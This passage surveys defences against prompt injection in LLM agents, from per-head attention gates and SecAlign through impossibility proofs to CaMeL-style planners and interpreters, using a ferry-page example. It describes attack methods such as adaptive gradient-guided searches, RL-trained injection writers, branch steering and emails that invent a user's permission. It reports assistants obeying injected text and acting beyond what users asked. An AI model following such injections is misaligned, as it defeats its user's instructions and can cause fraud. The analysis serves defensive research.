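Shilov and colleagues let each head set its own terms. Their design, Heads of Security, sorts tokens into trusted text, untrusted text and the chat template's own tokens, such as role tags. Each head learns a gate for every combination of reader and source. If $s_j$ is the head's ordinary score for token $j$, $c$ is the class of the token doing the reading and $c_j$ is the class of token $j$, the attention on $j$ becomes

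$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_{c,c_j})\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \sigma(g_{c,c_i})\,e^{s_i}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the learned number $g$ into a gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 1, the head attends to that source normally, and when it is near 0, the head gives the source almost no attention. Adding $\log \sigma(g)$ to the attention score has the same effect, so the gate is equivalent to the bias in Provenance-Aware Transformers, but with a separate table for each head. The rest of the model stays frozen. For Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. Both methods train on the same kind of preference pairs.

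Take one head at the point where the ferry assistant begins its reply, and suppose it is choosing between two tokens: "summarise" in the user's request and "recommend" in the hotel sentence. Both have a score of 2, so each gets half the attention. Now put a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text and leave the trusted gate at 1. The share of "recommend" falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{e^{2} + 0.1\,e^{2}} = \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 9\%.$$

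To get back to half, the hotel's owner has to find surrounding words that raise the score of "recommend" by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, because $0.1 \times e^{2.3} \approx 1$. Each tenfold tightening of the gate adds another 2.3, so a gate of 0.01 would require 4.6 and a gate of 0.001 would require 6.9. With the gate at 0.1, ten untrusted tokens with a score of 2 would together also match the single trusted one, and a web page has room for many more than ten.

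Attackers might still be unable to raise an attention score enough to overcome the gate. The score depends on the lengths of the query and key, and the network normalises each vector before computing them, so no wording can raise the score without limit. A gate that is closed far enough would therefore cap the share of attention that untrusted text receives in that head. Shilov and colleagues don't calculate such a cap, and considering one head greatly simplifies the model. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, some with open gates, and at least some heads must attend to a page for the model to summarise it. The design also treats the model's own output as trusted, so the gate doesn't restrict a command once the model has copied it there.

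### Whether a fixed label stops the search

Zhang and colleagues attribute their low white-box figures to the application assigning the labels. They argue that there is "no gradient signal" that could change a token's source, however the attacker rewrites the page. This is true, but the attacker doesn't need to change the label. The attacker only has to measure how different words on the page change the probability of the hotel recommendation. Those words still affect the keys that attention heads compare and the information that the heads carry forward.

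The gate does weaken that response. If an untrusted token has a share $p$ of a head's attention, a small rise in its score increases the share at the rate $p(1-p)$. At equal scores with no gate, the rate is 0.25. With a gate of 0.1 it is about 0.083, a third as much, which is still plenty to guide a search. A bias of −10 would cut it to about 0.00005. With a gradient that small, a gradient-guided search may make no progress even if a successful input exists. Zhang and colleagues don't publish the value of their bias, so their results could mean either that the model is secure or that the search stalled.

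Shilov and colleagues ran a better test of the gates. They took a strong published white-box attack and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, revise the attack program over 50 trials against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran the chosen version on 100 AgentDojo cases and 100 InjecAgent goals that had not been used to develop it. Each attack could add 120 tokens and use up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations.

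On AgentDojo, the attack reached a 50% success rate after about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations against the gates and $2.2$ to $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ against the undefended and SecAlign models. On InjecAgent, it needed $3 \times 10^{16}$ against the gates and about $0.9 \times 10^{16}$ without them. The gates therefore roughly tripled the computation the attack needed. A high-end graphics processor can do something like $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, so even the full attack would take only minutes. By the end, it had succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent goals against the gates, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign.

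The original attack succeeded on only 2% of the goals against the gates. After Sol revised it, the attack reached 90% on the same goals with the same budget, even though the labels were still fixed. Someone who had tested only the original attack could have wrongly concluded that fixed labels leave an optimiser nothing to exploit.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the gates showed no advantage over SecAlign against this attacker. With fifty times the budget per case, the attack succeeded on 12 of 20 cases with no defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Twenty cases are too few to rank the two defences.

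### Attackers who see only outputs

The gates did much better against RL-Hammer, which trains a model to write injections using only the target's responses. The table gives the highest success rate on 100 held-out InjecAgent goals by any attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained, including those trained on other targets. The team tested GPT-OSS-20B with both long and brief reasoning before it acts.

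| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Heads of Security | 10% | 36% | 1% |

SecAlign and the gates were trained on the same kind of data with the same loss, so the gap between their results is good evidence that it matters which part of the network training can change. An attacker without the weights must find a successful attack by chance before it can learn from one, so a threefold increase in the effort a guided search requires may mean a much larger increase for an unguided one.

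That also makes the lowest figures hard to interpret. The attacker that practised on the gated Llama never succeeded during training, and the 1% came from an attacker trained on SecAlign. On GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning, the attacker that practised on the gates succeeded in 3.2% of its training attempts and 3% of its test attempts. With low reasoning, it succeeded in 40% of its training attempts and 36% of its test attempts, the figure in the table. Once the attacker got regular feedback, the gates protected the model far less well, though still better than SecAlign. The same attacker succeeded only 4% of the time when the target reasoned for longer, so part of the protection in the first column comes from the reasoning.

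### Better role readings and fewer warnings

The gates seem to reduce role confusion. Shilov and colleagues trained the role probes of Ye and colleagues on GPT-OSS-20B with and without gates, then applied them to the model's activations during AgentDojo tasks. Without gates, the probes often classified tool output as another role. With gates, they classified it much more accurately throughout the network, and injected commands looked less like the user's words.

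This is a correlation, and it is less surprising than it first appears. Untrusted tokens have their own gates when they read earlier text, which leaves a trace in their activations. The probes for the gated model were trained on text with those gates switched on, so they may be detecting that trace. ASIDE's mark was also perfectly legible at the embedding, yet many attacks on ASIDE succeeded. A steering test like Russinovich's could show whether the clearer reading lowers the attack rates.

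Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the second group helps the model detect injections. To test this, they switched off the gates on one group of heads at a time and had the model summarise emails, a task in which it should flag any planted instructions.

| Gates in use | Obeyed the injection | Flagged the injection |
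|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only on heads that turn away | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only on heads that turn towards | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The result supports their guess, but with all the gates in use, the model flagged only 3% of the injections, down from 11%. A ferry assistant with these gates would probably leave out the hotel, but it would be less likely to tell the user that someone had tampered with the page. The gates that turn towards untrusted text did better here at both resisting injections and flagging them. But every version obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections, so the test is weak evidence of which would resist a determined attacker.

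### The cost to working agents

ASIDE left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to use tools. The gates avoid this problem, as well as SecAlign's failures on prompts with worked examples and on later turns of a conversation. If every token belongs to the same class, the gates cancel out and Llama behaves exactly as it did without them. Real conversations always contain template tokens, so the cancellation is never complete. Even so, on academic and mathematics questions with only trusted content, both gated models scored within 3.5 points of the original models.

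The gates had mixed results with untrusted content. On Llama-3.3-70B, they cut the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, which covers shopping, software projects and daily errands, the gates reduced that share from 33.7% to 18.3%. SecAlign raised it to 41.7%, but attacks succeeded more often than with the gates (5.4%, compared with 1.4%).

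The strongest security results on GPT-OSS-20B also come from a strict setting, which reduces the number of tasks the model completes. Shilov and colleagues trained four versions with different step sizes. Their headline version completed 41.7% of tasks on AgentDyn and 41.6% on WASP, a test of web browsing, while the undefended model completed 58.3% and 56.2%. The mildest version performed about as well as the undefended model, at 55.0% and 57.3%, but fixed attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against it 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the headline version.

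Learning a separate gate for each head does ease the trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. In one experiment, the team gave every head in GPT-OSS-20B the same fixed gate on untrusted text. At a strength of about 0.1 relative to other text, as in the worked example, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time and the model completed 50.8% of the tasks under attack. With the learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the model completed 59.6% of the tasks. When the team tightened the shared gate to about 0.04, completion fell to 22.6% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn. Provenance-Aware Transformers similarly apply a single bias across all heads, which is a further reason to doubt that they could read a fully labelled page.

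Both designs also need an attention score for each pair of tokens, because they add the bias to that score. Some newer architectures use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a running summary instead of computing a separate weight for each earlier token. Shilov and colleagues say that a purely linear model would need a different kind of gate.

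## Whether separation inside one network can be guaranteed

The gates on GPT-OSS-20B roughly tripled the computation an attack needed, but an attacker with that much computation still succeeded. A guarantee would have to rule out success no matter how much computation the attacker used. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar argue that no mechanism working only inside a shared network can provide such a guarantee.

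### The inseparability theorem

They join a trusted instruction $s$ and untrusted text $u$ into one input, $s \| u$. From this the network computes $Y(s\|u)$, a probability for every action it could take. Some of those actions carry authority: refusing a request, calling a tool, choosing which policy applies, or writing to memory. The symbol $\Pi$ keeps only these. The security property, called semantic-faithful control, is

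$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s\|u) = \Pi\,Y(s\|u'),$$

where $u \equiv u'$ means that two texts have the same meaning for the task. Someone could translate the ferry page into French or add a string of meaningless tokens, and the chance that the assistant calls a booking tool would have to stay exactly the same. GCG's strings violate this property in practice, since they add no meaning but can turn a refusal into compliance.

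Pant and colleagues argue that a defence inside the network can't perfectly tell which text to trust. An assistant has to attend to a page to summarise it, so the page's tokens feed into the activations that also determine the assistant's decisions, and the defence has to judge from those same activations. Training can teach the network to treat different wordings alike, but it covers a finite number of wordings, so an attacker can always write one it didn't cover.

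The claim about telling sources apart rests on a formula for the error rate of the best possible classifier, given an even mix of trusted and untrusted text:

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\big).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of activations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and the classifier is then wrong half the time. It is 1 when they don't overlap at all, which is the only case where the error is zero. At a distance of 0.98, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.98)$, or 1%.

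### Average errors and chosen inputs

The formula is a standard result in statistics, but it applies to text drawn at random. Suppose the 1% error consists entirely of untrusted passages labelled as trusted. Untrusted text is half the mix, so the classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary untrusted passages. The hotel's owner can test drafts on a copy of the model and publish only one that the classifier mislabels. The classifier is then wrong every time the assistant reads that page, even though its average error on random text is still 1%.

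The overlap could also be harmless. If it consisted of phrases such as "thank you", the classifier would make just as many mistakes, but the attacker would gain nothing. The average error, whether high or low, therefore doesn't indicate how often attacks will succeed.

Pant and colleagues add a version for attackers, which replaces ordinary untrusted text with the closest imitation of trusted text that an attacker with a given budget can produce. If that reduced the distance to 0.2, the error would be at least 40%. They don't estimate this distance for any real model. They expect it to shrink as the attacker's budget grows, but say they haven't proved it.

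### Gaps in the proof

In an ordinary model, trusted and untrusted activations are certain to overlap at the embedding layer, because a word has the same vector whatever its source. Activations in later layers also depend on context, and the proof only assumes that trusted and untrusted ones overlap there.

The evidence for that assumption is weak. Pant and colleagues took 300 texts from collections of system prompts and 300 from user messages, averaged each text's activations in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the difference between the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy. It was 0.61 at the embedding, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They read this as substantial overlap at every layer, but this measure can't show overlap, because two groups of points can be close together without sharing a single point. The two groups of texts also differed in wording, so the figures don't isolate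 what the network records about their source.

ASIDE doesn't fit the first step because its rotation gives a token one vector as an instruction and a different one as data. The paper acknowledges this and cites ASIDE as an early example of the separation it calls for. Many attacks on ASIDE still succeeded, so a model can fall outside this part of the theorem and still be insecure.

The final step of the proof has a more basic problem. The proof shows that correct behaviour on the wordings in training doesn't certify correct behaviour on a new wording, but it doesn't follow, as the final step claims, that the property fails on the new wording. Checking a calculator on a thousand sums can't prove that it gets every sum right, but it doesn't show that it gets any wrong. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that testing a finite number of wordings can't establish the guarantee.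 It leaves open whether some network has the property, and whether someone could prove it by analysing the weights.

The property also differs from resistance to injection. It is stricter in one respect, because a model violates it by calling the booking tool with a probability of 0.001% for one wording of the hotel sentence and 0.002% for another, although both probabilities are negligible. It is too weak in another respect, because it lets decisions depend on what the untrusted text means, so a model that obeyed every injected command, however worded, would satisfy it.

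Even a flawless proof would not show how much effort an attack takes, as Pant and colleagues themselves point out. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data written into a computer's memory ends up running as code. By their account, engineers took about three decades to contain those attacks, using layers of imperfect defences that made each attack harder.

Another impossibility theorem has a computer-checked proof but applies to a different kind of defence, a program that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a program can't give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe, all at once. Suppose risk rises smoothly along a line of prompts until it reaches the permitted limit. The program leaves every prompt just below the limit unchanged,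 so by continuity it must also leave the prompt exactly at the limit unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to a blocklist, which can treat two nearly identical prompts differently, and it explicitly excludes training and changes to the architecture.

The broad claim that attackers will always get past defences inside the model therefore remains a conjecture, though the record of adaptive attacks makes it plausible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also presents it as a conjecture.

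### Hard masks and separate encoders

The inseparability theorem does not apply to designs that enforce separation by construction. One such design is a hard mask, which sets the attention from some tokens to others to exactly zero. This removes the masked tokens from the calculation, so an attacker cannot restore their influence by rewording the text. The learned gates described earlier stay above zero, so they leave untrusted text with some influence.

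But the mask removes the timetable along with the hotel sentence. Suppose it blocks every route from the page to the reply, including routes through later messages that have read the page. For any two pages, the model must then give every possible reply $y$ the same probability:

$$p(y \mid \text{request}, \text{page}_1) = p(y \mid \text{request}, \text{page}_2).$$

A model whose decisions took in nothing from untrusted text would write the same summary for a ferry timetable and a soup recipe. Pant and colleagues call such a model "functionally useless", although they list hard masks as a solution.

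The mask can help only if one part of the network makes decisions and another produces content. A network might choose its tools from the user's request alone, with the page masked, and use the page only to write the summary. The page could then never trigger a payment, but it also couldn't prompt a useful action that the user hadn't foreseen. The hotel recommendation would still get through, because it is part of the text.

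Using separate encoders involves a similar choice. One network processes the instructions, another processes the data, and only a restricted kind of message passes between them. If the second network can send only a departure time, the hotel sentence cannot get through, but a false departure time can. If it can send free text, the attacker can send free text through it too. The paper names both designs but builds neither, so there are no measurements of how useful a model would remain under either.

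### Enforcement outside the model

The remaining exception is a separate program that controls what the model can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two language models, one that plans and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads it but can't use tools.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the ferry page and email the summary to a friend. The planner sees this request and a description of the available tools, but not the page. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

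```
page = fetch(ferry_url)
summary = reader("Summarise the ferry times", page)
send_email(to=friend, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the page and stores the text without showing it to the planner. It passes the text to the reader, which returns a summary. The interpreter stores the summary, labelled as coming from the web. Before sending the email, it can check the labels against a security policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people entitled to see it.

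If the page contains a command to send the user's contacts to a stranger, the reader may well obey it, but the reader can only return text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it, an injection can alter only the value of a variable. The planner wrote the whole program before anyone opened the page, and no line of it sends contacts to anyone. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds even if the reader has no resistance to injection.

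*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. A later rerun found a higher price once the security policies were on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, alongside an agent of their own called Randori. These are the results with GPT-5.2, counting only completed runs for CaMeL:

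| System | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by around 20 points or more either way. The attacks were also fixed, and many were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never call for, so setting the plan in advance was generally enough to block the attack.

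The one successful attack against CaMeL with GPT-5.2 came when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that carried out whichever tool call the file named, so the file controlled the agent's actions even though the plan was technically fixed.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found, for example, that untrusted text could lose its untrusted label when inserted into a longer string. They wrote Randori in a small programming language that attaches a label to every value, and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't affect what a policy protects unless the program explicitly accepts that data as trustworthy. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model's output, provided that the developer labels the sources correctly. So a guarantee is possible, but it covers the flow of data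 through a program and doesn't depend on the network's own judgement.

The protection also has to cover every boundary, including those between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, split AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent directing the rest. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. In every remaining success, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, whose planner then treated it as a trusted request. When the researchers sent such text through a separate channel that planners couldn't read, no attack succeeded. They had switched off CaMeL's policies, so these figures reflect the separation of planning from reading.

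On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance, running each agent under CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planner had fixed the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a ferry cancelled can look for another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes steps for a cancellation. CaMeL also runs much more slowly than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

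### False content in a fixed plan

A fixed plan doesn't protect the content that passes through it. In the ferry example, the reader might put the hotel recommendation in the summary, and the interpreter would email it to the friend as planned. A policy can check that the friend may receive text from the web, but checking whether the text is a fair summary requires understanding it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), whose design enforces rules on web requests, lists the meaning of free-form content as an open question for that design.

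False content can also change what an agent does. If a plan says "if the ferry is cancelled, book the bus", a page that falsely announces a cancellation makes the agent book the bus. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Each extra branch is another decision that an attacker can try to influence. In one of their attacks, the plan legitimately included dismissing cookie notices, and an advertisement disguised as one led the agent to a malicious site. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

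### When legitimacy depends on context

All these designs assume that an instruction in untrusted text should have no authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if the head did approve it, but the wording can be identical when the sender made the approval up. An agent that ignores all outside claims will refuse genuine refunds.

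They borrow from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. An attacker can lie about any of these, and each lie, if true, would make the action appropriate.

Their proof considers two situations that look the same to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the refund is legitimate, and in the other an attacker invented the approval. The agent must pay with the same probability $p$ in both, so

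$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine claim}} = 1.$$

An agent that pays 10% of the time in such cases falls for 10% of the frauds and refuses 90% of the honest claims. No training or architecture can reduce the sum of these two error rates, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the frauds from the honest claims.

Unlike the proof of the inseparability theorem, this one has no gap, but its result applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every application has one. They argue that these pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

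Their experiments don't quite test the theorem. An attacking model wrote and revised emails to make an assistant send a reply when the user had asked only for a summary. The revised emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The attacker succeeded mostly by inventing an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. But the assistant had the user's real request, and the invented message was inside an email from someone else. The assistant therefore had the information it needed to withhold the reply but failed to identify who was speaking, which a clearer role mark might have helped it do.

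In another test, an existing defence did worse than no defence. When the user had authorised only reading, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model replied to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, compared with 54.0% for the undefended Llama. It also replied to 85.1% of the emails that claimed no permission, so the false claims had little effect, and the model mainly failed to stay within what the user had asked for.

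### Replies to the argument from context

The best reply is verification, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss themselves. If an agent can check the department head's digital signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user, the two situations no longer look identical to it, and the theorem doesn't apply. They answer that each method covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. That is true, but an agent can decline to act on any claim it can't check. It would then never pay the attacker in the example. It would delay some honest refunds, but a delay usually does much less harm than a fraud.

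People have this problem too. A clerk can't detect a well-forged approval by reading it more carefully. Companies deal with this through rules about who may approve what, and an agent can work under the same rules.

The argument applies only to tasks in which outside text can legitimately change what the agent should do. Many tasks aren't like this, including the ferry example. Nothing that might honestly appear on the ferry page would entitle its author to cancel the user's request for a summary, so the agent loses nothing by always refusing such a command.

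Even in those tasks, clearer instructions help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads that mixed a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden request in 34% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, both rates fell to zero, though the older GPT-5.2 still failed in 12%.

Defence is hardest when the user deliberately gives a document authority. *AgentArmor* (2025) notes that defences which separate planning from execution can't deal with a user who tells the agent to follow instructions in a tool's output. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori could block these attacks by never letting a file determine a payment, but then it couldn't do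 what the user had asked. A limit on the amount or a list of approved recipients would reduce the damage, but to stop the fraud, someone would have to check that the file was genuine.
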